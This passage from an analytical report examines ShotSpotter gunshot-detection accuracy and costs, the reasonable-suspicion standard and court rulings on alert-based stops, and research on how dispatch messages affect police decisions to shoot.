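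| Durham, 2022–23 | Evidence of a shooting and a crime report | 16.3% | 54% | 20% |
| St. Louis, first response, 2021–25 | A complaint number, which police assign when they record a crime | 6.1% | 20% | 8% |

The rows may differ because of how officers searched or how confirmation was defined, as well as because of the software. Elsewhere, the confirmed share ranges from about 8% in Indianapolis to 43% in Winston-Salem, and Chicago's inspector general reported about 9%. These percentages are not a safe basis for ranking cities or vendors.

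New York's police department told the auditors that it was open to a better standard but that nobody had recommended one. A department could get a much better estimate of how often alerts are right by drawing a random sample of them and searching each location thoroughly in daylight. It should also search random spots on the same streets to learn how often old casings turn up where there was no alert. The searches would take officers' time, but a few hundred would be far fewer than St. Louis has already made.

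### The cost in patrol time

False and unconfirmed alerts take officers away from other work. New York officers spent an estimated 426.9 hours in June 2023 on alerts they did not confirm, assuming one officer went to each. VerBruggen points out that this comes to about a minute per officer over the month. That average is still an incomplete measure of the burden, because the effect depends on who was free when somebody else called for help.

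Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied ShotSpotter in Chicago, where the city sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. An average of 3.35 officers spent around 20 minutes at each scene, so the alerts used about 75 officer-hours a day. If only one officer had gone to each, the total would have been 23 hours.

Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts, at different times from January 2017 to May 2018. The two economists compared how response times changed in districts that had just received it with changes in districts that had not. They looked at Priority 1 calls, which concern immediate threats to life or property. After ShotSpotter arrived, dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to find an officer for these calls. The time until officers reached the scene rose by about two minutes (13%), and the chance of an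 arrest fell by 9%.

The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as expected if the alerts were causing them. The dispatch result is more reliable than the arrival result, because about 45% of the arrival times were missing. Chicago also opened new crime centres at about the same time as it introduced the sensors, which makes their effects harder to separate. Cook and Soliman state in a footnote that they do not endorse the findings, but they don't explain why. In Durham, alerts added only about 2% to the citywide number of calls of the same priority.

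VerBruggen calculates that Chicago's 75 hours a day come to about 12 minutes a month for each officer in the department. But most of those officers are not on patrol at two in the morning, and in St. Louis most alerts come at night, when fewer officers are working. After St. Louis extended ShotSpotter to the Dutchtown area in March 2025, dispatching officers to gunfire calls took nearly nine minutes longer than the trend in a neighbouring area would suggest, though that estimate is statistically uncertain. Officers also spent nearly five minutes less investigating each call. Shorter searches find fewer casings, so a busy department may confirm fewer alerts even if the system is as precise as before.

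After Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, responses to Priority 1 emergencies became 4.2 minutes faster on average in areas that had lost their sensors, according to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that this is a simple before-and-after comparison. The project's director, Robert Vargas, has acknowledged that he did not mean to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The faster responses are consistent with Topper and Ferrazares' result but add little support for it, because staffing or call volumes may also have changed.

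### What the alerts achieve

Police do arrive sooner with gunshot alerts. In Durham, the median response time to gunfire calls fell by 74 seconds more in the trial area than the trend in the rest of the city would predict. In New York, officers reached the scene of alerts 98 seconds faster than the scene of 911 calls about outdoor shots. The police department argues that the real advantage is larger, because residents may hesitate before calling and nobody can measure that delay.

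In Durham, officers also confirmed 73 shootings that they knew about only from ShotSpotter. They collected evidence in 71 of these cases and made arrests in seven, six of them connected to the gunfire. In another case, an alert came less than a minute before the first 911 call, and officers stopped a wounded man's bleeding. Cook and Soliman thought it plausible that the alert saved his life.

Police rarely need the sensors to learn that somebody has been shot. Of the 52 incidents in the Durham trial area in which somebody was shot, residents reported 50 and ShotSpotter detected 26. Eight of the misses were system failures, including three in which a company reviewer wrongly rejected the sound. In Chicago, officers gave aid to gunshot victims after 160 alerts in the first nine months of 2024, and only eight of those incidents had no 911 call.

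A fall in gun violence is the hardest benefit to establish. In Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, describes a study he led as the largest evaluation of the technology so far. His team used more than 15 years of records from Chicago and Kansas City to compare areas that received sensors with similar areas that did not. Northeastern University's *What Does the Science Say About ShotSpotter* reports that police responded faster, located victims better and recovered more evidence, but the promised increase in arrests and fall in gun violence did not follow.

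These results don't rule out a small effect. In Kansas City, the estimates for fatal shootings ranged from a 23% fall to a 30% rise. The Chicago estimates were more precise, ranging from 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more fatal shootings in each of the 14 districts studied, or about 10 fewer to 35 more in total. Mares and colleagues found about 40% fewer gun assaults in Dutchtown than expected, but they had only six months of data and 28 assaults, and they call the result promising rather than conclusive.

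Piza and VerBruggen draw different conclusions from much the same evidence. Piza thinks the evidence supports Chicago's decision to cancel the system. VerBruggen argues that the system costs a large city well under 1% of its police budget, and that preventing even one killing a year might justify the expense. He regards the choice as a judgement call that depends on whether a department has enough staff to answer the alerts and process the evidence. That condition seems right, and it also applies to oversight, because an officer with another emergency waiting has less time to find out whether an alert was true.

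### Where the largest users stand

About 170 cities were using ShotSpotter in October 2025, by VerBruggen's count. Cities that have tried gunshot detection and stopped include Atlanta, San Antonio, Charlotte and Durham.

Chicago may soon bring back gunshot detection. Mayor Brandon Johnson promised a replacement when he ended ShotSpotter (CBS News, *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council*). In October 2026, the city was preparing a pilot of new public safety technology (Moreno, 2026, *Chicago launches public safety technology pilot two years after ShotSpotter ended*). In November, voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum on resuming gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On 18 November, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day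 deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

New York's police department sought to renew its ShotSpotter contract until December 2027. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the comptroller sent the renewal back that February because it broke procurement rules, partly by adding an option for another year. The audit's findings on accuracy played no part in that decision. According to VerBruggen's review, published eight months later, New York was still responding to alerts, sometimes with drones.

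Detroit has invited bids from gunshot detection companies and plans to extend coverage to two more precincts, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). Detroit and Chicago can still avoid New York's scoring formula by requiring the winning company to report every alert it sends and by paying for a sample of thorough searches before they renew the contract.

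## Deciding whether a gunshot alert justifies a stop

When officers find somebody at the scene of a gunshot alert, they have to judge both whether a gun was fired there and whether that person fired it. Even a perfectly accurate detector is evidence only that a gun was fired, because microphones pick up the sound of a shot but nothing about who fired it. Officers can easily confuse the two questions, since the person in front of them is often their only lead.

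Reasonable suspicion, the American standard for a brief stop, concerns the second claim. An officer without reasonable suspicion can still approach someone and ask questions, but that person may decline to answer and leave.

### The chance that a given person is the shooter

Suppose that a third of alerts are real gunfire, which is possible given the confirmed shares that cities report. Suppose also that after real gunfire the shooter is still in view one time in four when police arrive, and that five people are on the street. If nothing distinguishes them, the chance that any one of them fired is:

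1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/60, or about 1.7%

If officers detained all five people after each of 12 such alerts, they would stop 60 people, of whom one, on average, would be a shooter. These inputs are illustrative, and the true values could be several times higher or lower, but the calculation still shows how much each further observation is worth.

| What the officer learns on arrival | What changes in the calculation | Chance for each person |
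|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Nothing | 1.7% |
| The person is running away | The odds double, if shooters run twice as often as other people | 3.3% |
| Fresh casings are lying on the pavement | The gunfire is now certain | 5% |
| The officer got there within seconds | The shooter is still in view three times in four | 5% |
| Only one person is in view | One candidate instead of five | 8.3% |
| The person fits a witness's description of the shooter | The odds rise 18-fold, if the description fits 90% of shooters and 5% of other people | 23% |
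| Fresh casings, arrival within seconds and only one person in view | All three inputs | 75% |

Officers usually search for casings, and fresh ones almost prove that there was a shooting. But even with fresh casings, each of the five people has only a 5% chance of being the shooter. Running is weak evidence because bystanders also run from gunfire, and some people avoid the police for unrelated reasons. A witness's description is much stronger evidence because it concerns the person.

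Officers aren't expected to do this calculation on the street, but a reviewer can apply the same distinction to a stop report by crossing out everything that only supports the claim that a gun was fired. The remaining facts are the officer's grounds for suspecting the person stopped.

### What Chicago officers recorded

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers the 50,176 alerts that the city sent police to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers reported evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Leaving out the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

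Some of those 4,556 cases may not have involved a gunshot. More than 1,000 were for unlawful use or possession of a firearm. If a firework sets off an alert and an officer stops a man and finds an illegal pistol in his pocket, the alert counts as linked to a gun crime, although the pistol doesn't show what caused the bang. A department that stops more people can therefore make its alerts look more accurate.

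The inspector general's staff matched 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to at least one recorded stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in total, and as many as seven after a single alert.

| What officers recorded | Alerts | Share of the 1,056 alerts with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pat-down for weapons | 825 | 78% |
| At least one search | 342 | 32% |
| At least one arrest | 244 | 23% |
| At least one gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

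If each of those 152 alerts involved one armed person, officers found a gun on or near about one in 11 of the people they stopped. Taking an illegal gun off the street has value regardless of who fired the shots. But the other ten in every 11 people were stopped too, and most of them were probably patted down.

The small number of stops may mean that officers were selective, that the street was usually empty, or that officers did not file a report or filed it under another number. At least 468 stops followed alerts that officers closed without a case report, so they had apparently found no crime of any kind.

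Two of the stop reports show how differently officers can use an alert. In one, officers on their way to an alert saw a car speeding away from the area, which gave them a reason to suspect its driver in particular. They stopped the car and saw the butt of a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. The driver, who had a felony conviction, later said he was sorry and that nobody had got hurt.

In the other case, an alert for a single shot led officers to the side of a building, and a man walked out from there. They stopped him and patted him down because of bulges in his pockets, which turned out to be a can of beer and a glass pipe. A search then produced a small amount of crack cocaine. The officers arrested him, so the stop counts as productive in the statistics. But the only thing connecting him to the gunfire was where he had been walking, and nobody charged him with a gun offence.

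SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general audited the police department's use of the tool, not the tool itself, and worked from incomplete data. Both points are correct, but officers' use of the tool is what matters for judging their oversight. The department also caused some of the gaps in the data. Officers were required to write the alert's ten-digit number on each stop report, but in about 80% of the matched reports they wrote only the last five.

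### Using an area's past alerts against someone

The inspector general's staff also searched the written part of stop reports for mentions of ShotSpotter. They found another 1,366 reports that mentioned it but had no alert number, and read a sample of 72. In 13 of these, the officer identified a specific alert in the text. In ten, the officer was not responding to a particular alert but cited the area's frequent alerts as a reason for the stop or for what happened during it. If the sample were typical, about 190 of the 1,366 reports would cite frequent alerts in this way, though the margin of error is wide because the sample is so small.

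In one of the ten stops, a man crossing the street raised his middle finger at passing officers and swore at them. They noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket and wrote that, "due to many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby, they believed it might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon. In another, officers approached a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb. A passenger adjusted his waistband, leaned forward and trembled, and an officer patted him down, partly because of the area. He had no weapon either. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who grabbed his waistband, sprinted away from the officers and later threw a gun onto a roof.

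The law professor Elizabeth Joh sees these reports as evidence that the technology changed how officers police. *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) starts from research on aircraft cockpits. When autopilots were introduced, pilots acquired new tasks, ignored functions they did not understand and flew differently. Designers had expected the machines to take over some of the crew's tasks and leave the rest of the work unchanged, an expectation engineers call the substitution myth.

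Joh applies this to Chicago. The police department bought a system to send officers to particular shootings, but some officers used its output to form general beliefs about neighbourhoods. No directive told them how many alerts, over what period, would make a place suspicious, and the reports gave no such numbers. "Many alerts" became a mental shortcut that each officer could apply at will. Officers were still using their discretion, but this was harder to see because their impressions of a neighbourhood now looked like data.

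Joh concedes that this resembles an older habit. Courts have long let officers mention that a stop took place in a "high crime area", often without asking for proof. That resemblance is also the main weakness in her argument. The inspector general had no comparable reports from before the sensors arrived, so we can't rule out that the same officers might have made the same stops and used the older phrase. The evidence shows that alerts had entered officers' reasoning, but not how many stops they added.

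An area's alert count is very weak evidence about a person walking through it. The count depends on where the city put its sensors, and it includes every firework that a reviewer mistook for a gunshot. Officers who cite both "frequent alerts" and "a high-crime area" may be counting one fact twice, because cities tend to put the sensors where recorded crime is high.

### Whether alerts lead to more stops than 911 calls

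Police also stop people after residents call to report gunfire, so a fair test of the technology compares alerts with those calls. *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with Chicago records, using two statistical methods. A Knox test checks whether more pairs of events, such as an alert and an arrest, fall close together in place and time than chance would produce. A point process test models how the rate of one kind of event changes after another kind occurs nearby.

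Stops and arrests clustered around both gunshot alerts and 911 calls. According to the abstract of *Space-Time Association*, the relative effect of the two was consistent across racial groups in most comparisons, and the exceptions formed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that gunshot detection may not add to the racial disparities that already result from the usual police response to gunfire. Piza summarized the finding in plain language in Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024), under the heading "No increase in enforcement compared with 911 calls".

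This is good evidence that officers don't treat people near an alert much more harshly than people near a 911 call, but it doesn't show whether a city with sensors makes more stops overall. A St. Louis study cited by the inspector general found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the sensors arrived, while police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%. Even if officers stop people equally often after alerts and calls, more responses will mean more stops, mainly of people who live near the sensors. In Chicago, the nonwhite share of the population was about twice as high in the covered area as in the rest of the city, though gun crime rates there were also up to 1.5 times as high.

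Officers may also meet more people per response. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) uses location data from Chicago patrol cars to show that officers halted at the scene of 74% of alerts and 61% of 911 calls about shots fired. They also parked slightly closer to the reported spot when responding to alerts. A test of whether stops cluster around individual alerts could easily miss the stops that worry Joh, in which an officer relies on alerts from weeks or months before.

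### *United States v. Rickmon*

American courts decide whether an officer had reasonable suspicion by looking at everything the officer knew at the time, which lawyers call the totality of the circumstances. The courts don't set a numerical threshold. The standard is well below "more likely than not", but the officer needs more than a hunch.

In *United States v. Rickmon* (Flaum, 2020), the Seventh Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider a stop based partly on ShotSpotter. At 4:40 one Sunday morning in July 2018, the system reported two shots on North Ellis Street, a short dead-end street in Peoria, Illinois. As Officer Travis Ellefritz drove there, the dispatcher announced a second alert for three more shots and relayed that several cars were leaving and a man was running away. About five minutes after the first alert, Ellefritz saw one car coming up the otherwise empty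 street, blocked its path and ordered it to stop.

The two men inside pointed back down the street, shouting "They are down there!", and Ellefritz saw a crowd of 15 to 20 people at the far end. The passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had a bullet wound in his leg. There was a handgun under his seat. Because he had a criminal record, he received 75 months in prison for possessing it.

Two of the three judges upheld the stop. Judge Joel Flaum compared an alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that a single one could amount to reasonable suspicion. He found enough in five factors taken together:

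- the reports, which included information from a 911 call as well as two alerts
- the danger of a shooting that might still be going on
- how soon and how close to the gunfire the stop took place
- the lack of other traffic at that hour
- the officer's experience of answering gunfire calls on those blocks.

Flaum refused to count another 911 caller's report of heavy gunfire and five cars heading north, which would have helped the prosecution, because the dispatcher never told Ellefritz about it. A stop has to rest on what the officer knew when making it. An auditor should apply the same rule by reconstructing what was on the officer's screen and radio at the moment of the stop and disregarding anything that turned up later, including a gun.

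Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because almost nothing connected the gunfire with this car. The shooter could have run off, as the caller's report suggested, or gone into a nearby house. People drive before dawn on Sundays to get to bakery jobs or go home from parties. She also asked whether the same emergency would have allowed police to force their way into every house on the street. Nobody suggested that Rickmon had fired the shots, and his wound made him look more like a victim.

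Wood also noted Ellefritz's admission that he would have stopped any car he saw on North Ellis Street. The dispatcher's report made the stop more reasonable than the alerts alone would have, but the admission suggests that he exercised little judgement, since nothing about the car itself mattered to his decision. The majority could reply that an officer alone at night, heading towards a gunfight, has little time to find out more. But its reasoning is about the place and the hour, and would have applied equally to a nurse driving to an early shift.

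The judges did not decide how reliable ShotSpotter is. Rickmon had complained that Peoria's police kept no record of how many alerts were false, and the evidence contained no such figure. When a department doesn't track false alerts, defendants have little evidence to challenge an alert in court. In 2021, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Later rulings

In *State v. Avan Rondell Nimmer* (2022), the Wisconsin Supreme Court also upheld a stop on the totality of the circumstances. The opinion discusses "blading", which means turning sideways to hide a gun from an officer. Behaviour like this at least concerns the individual, though people also turn away from police for other reasons.

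Three of the justices wanted to go further and require less suspicion when the suspected crime is more serious, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). A city might reasonably accept more mistaken stops after gunfire than after a theft, because a gunman who gets away may kill someone. But the seriousness of a shooting doesn't make it more likely that a particular passer-by did it. If the starting chance is 1.7%, a lower threshold mainly means stopping more bystanders.

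The most recent major ruling, from May 2026, is *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster* (Dougherty, 2026). At about two one morning in September 2019, Officer Nathan Powers was driving to an alert for one shot on a residential street in Pittsburgh when a second alert reported four more. He arrived 10 to 15 seconds later. Jamar Foster was getting out of a parked car and walking towards a house, while a woman in the passenger seat seemed to be grabbing for her things. They were the only people outside. Foster ignored orders to come back, and officers drew their guns and forced him to the ground in handcuffs. He had no weapon on him, but he was drunk, and a court convicted him of drink-driving and driving with a suspended licence.

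Foster argued that the lower courts had given too much weight to his being near an alert, and that an alert, like an anonymous tip, should need corroboration. Innocence Project's *Foster Amicus Brief* (2025), filed in his support, added that alerts lead to evidence of gun crime too rarely to be reliable without corroboration. The prosecution replied that a machine, unlike an anonymous caller, can't lie out of malice, and that no human element was involved. The second claim is wrong, because a company employee reviews each sound before police receive an alert. The prosecution also argued that Foster had lost the right to challenge the system's accuracy by not doing so earlier.

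Justice Kevin Dougherty wrote for the majority that the stop was lawful. TribLive quotes him as writing that "none of the aforementioned factors alone may be sufficient", so the ruling does not establish that an alert alone justifies a stop. Pennsylvania Capital-Star's *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (2026) reports that the court was sharply divided. Justice Christine Donohue dissented. Wecht (2026), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, joined almost all of her opinion but refused to treat a neighbourhood's "high crime" reputation as relevant, calling its relevance a "legal fiction". The evidence for the area's reputation in this case was the officer's agreement at the hearing that it "has its hot spots" and that this section had been one in the past.

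The police had stronger grounds for suspicion in Foster's case than an alert alone would give, as the illustrative figures show. If two people are in view and the shooter is still there three times in four, each person has a 12.5% chance of being the shooter when a third of alerts are real, and a 37.5% chance when the gunfire is certain. How suspicious Foster looked therefore depended heavily on the alert's accuracy, which the prosecution said he could no longer dispute. Powers also testified that an alert takes 30 to 45 seconds to reach the police, so he had arrived 40 to 60 seconds after the last shots rather than 10 to 15.

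The police found out who had fired. According to the criminal complaint, there were casings beside the car and a pistol in the woman's bag, and she said she had fired it by accident. The court left this out of its reasoning because the prosecution had not presented it at the hearing on the stop. The alerts were right and the shooter was one of the two people present, but it wasn't Foster, whom officers had ordered back at gunpoint. His arrest also violated his parole, and his lawyer told TribLive that Foster went back to prison for nearly two years.

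None of these three courts relied on an alert alone. They also saw an unusual selection of stops. Defendants normally challenge a stop because police found something that prosecutors want to use, so judges seldom hear from people whom officers stopped, patted down and released. The law review article *Bang!* makes the related criticism that ShotSpotter gives courts a reason to defer to the police when a detention was brief and an officer's hunch proved correct. In Chicago's records, 812 of the 1,056 alerts with stops led to no arrest. A city that wants to know whether its officers use alerts properly has to examine those stops itself.

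### The prosecution of Michael Williams

Prosecutors can also treat the two claims as one. Joh recounts the case of Michael Williams, who picked up an acquaintance on Chicago's South Side on 31 May 2020. Williams told police that someone in another car had shot at him. The bullet hit his passenger, who died two days later. Prosecutors charged Williams with the killing, relying mainly on a ShotSpotter alert for the intersection and on video of him running a red light.

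The defence had good reason to question the alert, because the software had classified the sound as a firework with 98% confidence and a company employee had changed the label to a gunshot. ShotSpotter has strongly disputed the Associated Press investigation from which Joh takes her account. Everyone agreed that somebody had shot the passenger. The main question was whether the gun had been inside or outside the car, and a microphone could not show that even if the alert was flawless. A judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence after Williams had spent eleven months in jail.

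### Two police shootings in Chicago

In March 2021, an officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo, according to a news report republished by the Pulitzer Center. Someone had fired a gun, so the alert was correct. Toledo appeared to be holding a gun moments before his death, but video appears to show that he had dropped it and was raising empty hands when the officer fired.

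The alert explains why officers were there and expected a gun, but not the decision to shoot, which depended on what the officer saw in the last second or so. Better verification of the alert would have confirmed the gunfire and sent the same officers to the same place. A safeguard could have saved Toledo only if it affected how officers chased and confronted a suspect.

In the second shooting, in January 2024, police answering an alert fired at a boy who was playing with fireworks. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) cites an account of it by Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as an example of the harm alerts can do. The alert may have contributed more here than in the first shooting, because officers who have just received a report of gunfire may mistake the next bang for another shot. The officer still had to decide whether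 the boy was holding a gun, and got it wrong.

A 911 call could also have brought armed officers to either scene. But a dispatcher can ask a caller what they saw, and a caller looking out a window might have mentioned a child with fireworks.

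## Checking what dispatch tells officers before they arrive

Patrol officers on their way to a call get most of their information about it from dispatch, often in a sentence or two. Dispatch can describe a frightened neighbour's report and a camera detection in the same few words. At Kenwood, for example, officers heard only about a suspicious person with a weapon. Anyone judging what an officer did at the scene needs to know what dispatch said, who chose the wording and what it left out.

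### From a call to an instruction

Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, draws partly on her own time as a call-taker in the Midwest. She divides call-taking into extracting, interpreting and classifying information. The call-taker asks what is happening, where, and who is involved, and works out what the answers mean, which often prompts more questions. The call-taker then picks an incident type from a fixed list in the dispatch software. Each type has a priority level, which affects how many cars go, how fast they drive and what the officers expect to find. A dispatcher, who in some centres is also the call-taker, sends a car and radios the essentials to the officers.

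| Step | What can go wrong | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the caller | Nobody asks whether the caller saw a weapon or only heard about one | Transcribe, translate, or answer non-emergency calls |
| Choosing an incident type and priority | The caller was unsure, but no code fits an unsure caller | Suggest a code |
| Choosing a car | The nearest officer goes instead of one who knows the family | Recommend a car |
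| Telling the officer | The message leaves out doubts, or who saw what | Summarise the call and send it to the officer's screen |

Call-takers tend to err on the side of sending too much. Gillooly compares this to the way police officers think about risk, accepting errors as long as they aren't disastrous. National guidance lists the facts to collect but gives no advice on how to classify a call when the caller is unsure. In older studies, officers at some centres downgraded 20% to 40% of crime calls after seeing the scene. Sending too many officers is often right when lives may be at stake, but those officers also arrive expecting something worse than they find.

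Her main example is the arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Harvard professor, in July 2009. Gates came home to a jammed front door, and he and his driver pushed at it. A caller, unsure what was happening, rang 911. Dispatch then radioed a "possible B and E in progress" (breaking and entering) and said two suspects had "barged" their way in. Sergeant James Crowley arrested Gates after an argument at the house, six minutes after dispatch sent Crowley there. Gillooly argues that the call-taker had made the caller's uncertain report sound more threatening.

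One case can't show that different words would have prevented the arrest. Two official reviews put more weight on how Crowley treated Gates, who was in his own home, walked with a cane and had identification. But neither examined the call, one of the points where the encounter might have gone differently.

Scripted questions may help. At some medical dispatch centres that use them, call-takers correctly code 98.5% of calls about obvious or expected deaths, though those are unusually clear cases. Transform911's *Transforming 911 Report* explains that scripts are meant to prevent both unnecessary dispatches and underestimated emergencies.

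### The doubts missing from the Tamir Rice call

On 22 November 2014, a man in Cleveland called 911 about somebody pointing a pistol at people in a playground. He said the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun was "probably fake", though he also found the scene very frightening, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Closing of Investigation into 2014 Officer Involved Shooting*. The dispatcher broadcast a highest-priority call about a black male who "keeps pulling a gun out of his pants and pointing it at people", but left out both of the caller's doubts.

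Officer Timothy Loehmann fired within two seconds of opening the patrol car door and killed Tamir Rice, who was 12. Rice had been playing with an airsoft pistol that looked almost exactly like a real Colt.

In the Tamir Rice shooting, the call-taker did not tell the dispatcher about the caller's doubts, and the city suspended her for eight days. CBS News' *911 dispatcher, police officer suspended for roles in Tamir Rice shooting* reports that former county prosecutor Timothy McGinty thought the shooting might have been avoided if she had passed them on. That is plausible, but nobody can know. Rice was 5 feet 7 inches tall and his pistol looked real, so careful officers would have had to consider that the caller might be wrong.

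The doubts would have mattered most before the officers got out of the car. Officers who think they may be meeting a child with a toy have a reason to stop at a distance and call out to him. These officers drove across the park up to him, and their car slid on the wet ground about 40 feet further than the driver intended.

The omission also affected how the law treated the shooting. American law judges an officer's force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene. Federal prosecutors noted that the two officers believed they would face a grown man with a real gun, and concluded that there was too little evidence for charges. An omission by dispatch can therefore make an officer's mistake easier to defend, so a review that looks only at the officer will miss part of the cause.

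### Taylor's experiment with 306 officers

The criminologist Paul Taylor, a former police officer, tested the effect of a wrong dispatch message in a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers, which he reported in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). The officers came from 18 agencies in two states and had an average of 11 years' experience. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure.

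Each officer stood alone in front of a simulator screen with a laser pistol and listened to a dispatcher report a possible trespass. An unfamiliar white man was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About 100 officers heard nothing more. In an update, the dispatcher told half of the others that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

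A video then showed the man with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed either a handgun or a phone, as if to film. Each officer was randomly assigned to see one of the two versions.

| What dispatch had added | Shot the man when he produced a phone | Shot the man when he produced a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
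| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Officers who had heard about a gun were more than twice as likely to shoot an unarmed man as those who had heard nothing about what he was holding. They still exercised some judgement, since 38% didn't shoot when they saw a phone, while all of them shot when they saw a gun. But the wrong message made them much worse at telling a phone from a gun.

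Officers made much better decisions when dispatch correctly told them about the phone. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release, Taylor argues from this that officers were trying to get the decision right, not simply putting their own safety first, and that they interpreted the man's movements based on what they had heard.

On the street, false reassurance could also get an officer killed by delaying the response to a gun. Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone took much longer to fire when the man drew a gun, although he did not report how long the delay was.

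The officers did not seem to know that the message had influenced them. When Taylor later asked why they had or hadn't fired, they often pointed to the way the man pulled his hand from his pocket, and none mentioned dispatch, according to Inlander's *Study*. A reviewer who asks an officer whether the radio message affected their decision will probably get a sincere but unreliable answer.

Each percentage in the phone column is based on only about 50 officers, so it is imprecise. The gap between 62% and 6% is far too large to be chance, but the true figure for the officers who expected a gun could easily be 50% or 75%. The experiment also used only one scenario, in which the man always made a sudden, threatening movement. Half the officers faced a real gun, a far larger share than on ordinary trespass calls. Officers in the simulator only had to decide whether to shoot, but on the street they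 may be able to wait behind a car and talk. The results are therefore good evidence that a wrong message increases mistaken shootings, but not of how often such shootings happen.

A smaller simulator study, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020), had a similar result. It found that the threat in the dispatch message affected the decision more than the suspect's race did.

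### How a message changes what an officer sees

An officer who has heard "gun" from dispatch might arrive already inclined to shoot, or might arrive undecided and then mistake a phone for a gun. These two problems call for different remedies, and *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) used a mathematical model to separate them.

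In their diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence moment by moment until there is enough for a decision. We can picture a dot drifting up and down between two lines. If it reaches the upper line, the person shoots, and if it reaches the lower line, the person doesn't. The model has four parts:

- the starting point, which is nearer the upper line if the person is inclined to shoot before seeing anything
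- the drift rate, which is how strongly the evidence pushes the dot towards one line or the other
- the threshold, which is the distance between the lines and so the amount of evidence the person requires
- the non-decision time, which covers things like moving a finger.

If the dot starts halfway between the lines and the noise has a standard size, the chance of shooting is:

1/(1 + e^(−v × a))

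Here v is the drift rate, a is the threshold and e is about 2.718. When the man is holding a phone, the evidence points towards not shooting, so v is negative. If v is −2 and a is 1.5, the chance of shooting him by mistake is about 5%. If a false message halves the strength of the evidence, so that v is −1, the chance rises to 18%. These numbers are illustrative.

Johnson and his colleagues estimated the four parts from the speed and accuracy of real decisions. Students and police officers looked at photographs of men holding guns or harmless objects and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half the photographs, a message described the man as armed. It was right three times in four, and the participants knew that it would sometimes be wrong. In the last of the three studies, officers made these errors:

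| Message before the photograph | Shot an unarmed man | Failed to shoot an armed man |
|---|---|---|
| Described the man as armed | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Did not mention a weapon | 13.3% | 25.0% |

The message mainly changed the drift rate. When it was correct, people took in the evidence of a gun faster, and when it was wrong, seeing a harmless object moved them less strongly towards holding fire. The starting point moved away from shooting, which surprised the researchers. To check their method, they gave students more points for shooting, and the starting point then moved towards shooting as expected.

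These results suggest that telling officers to keep an open mind may not do much good. An officer can arrive with no intention of shooting and still see a phone as a gun. Raising the threshold looks more promising. In the example above, increasing a from 1.5 to 3 brings the chance of a mistake back down from 18% to 5%, because the officer waits for twice as much evidence. Officers have time to wait if they stop further away or take cover. Taylor likewise recommends tactics that give officers more time.

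The message had a smaller effect here than in Taylor's simulator, perhaps because these participants knew it could be wrong. But pressing a button in response to a photograph is very different from facing a man who points something at you, so we can't attribute the gap to the warning. Students who received no information in advance showed racial bias in their errors, but this bias disappeared when accurate information told them the man's race beforehand. Officers' errors showed no significant racial bias with or without that information.

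### What a priority code does

Most calls don't involve a gun, and for those calls the priority code may be the strongest signal officers receive. Gillooly (2022), in *Lights and Sirens*, studied 20,764 calls to a dispatch centre in south-east Michigan, all about mental health crises or assaults in public.

The study relied on the fact that chance largely determines which call-taker answers a given call. Some of the centre's 31 call-takers gave the high-priority code much more readily than others for the same kind of call. If officers also rated the calls of these "alarmist" call-takers as more serious after seeing the scene, the difference probably came from the call-taker rather than the incident. Simply comparing high-priority calls with low-priority ones would prove little, since the high-priority ones are usually more serious.

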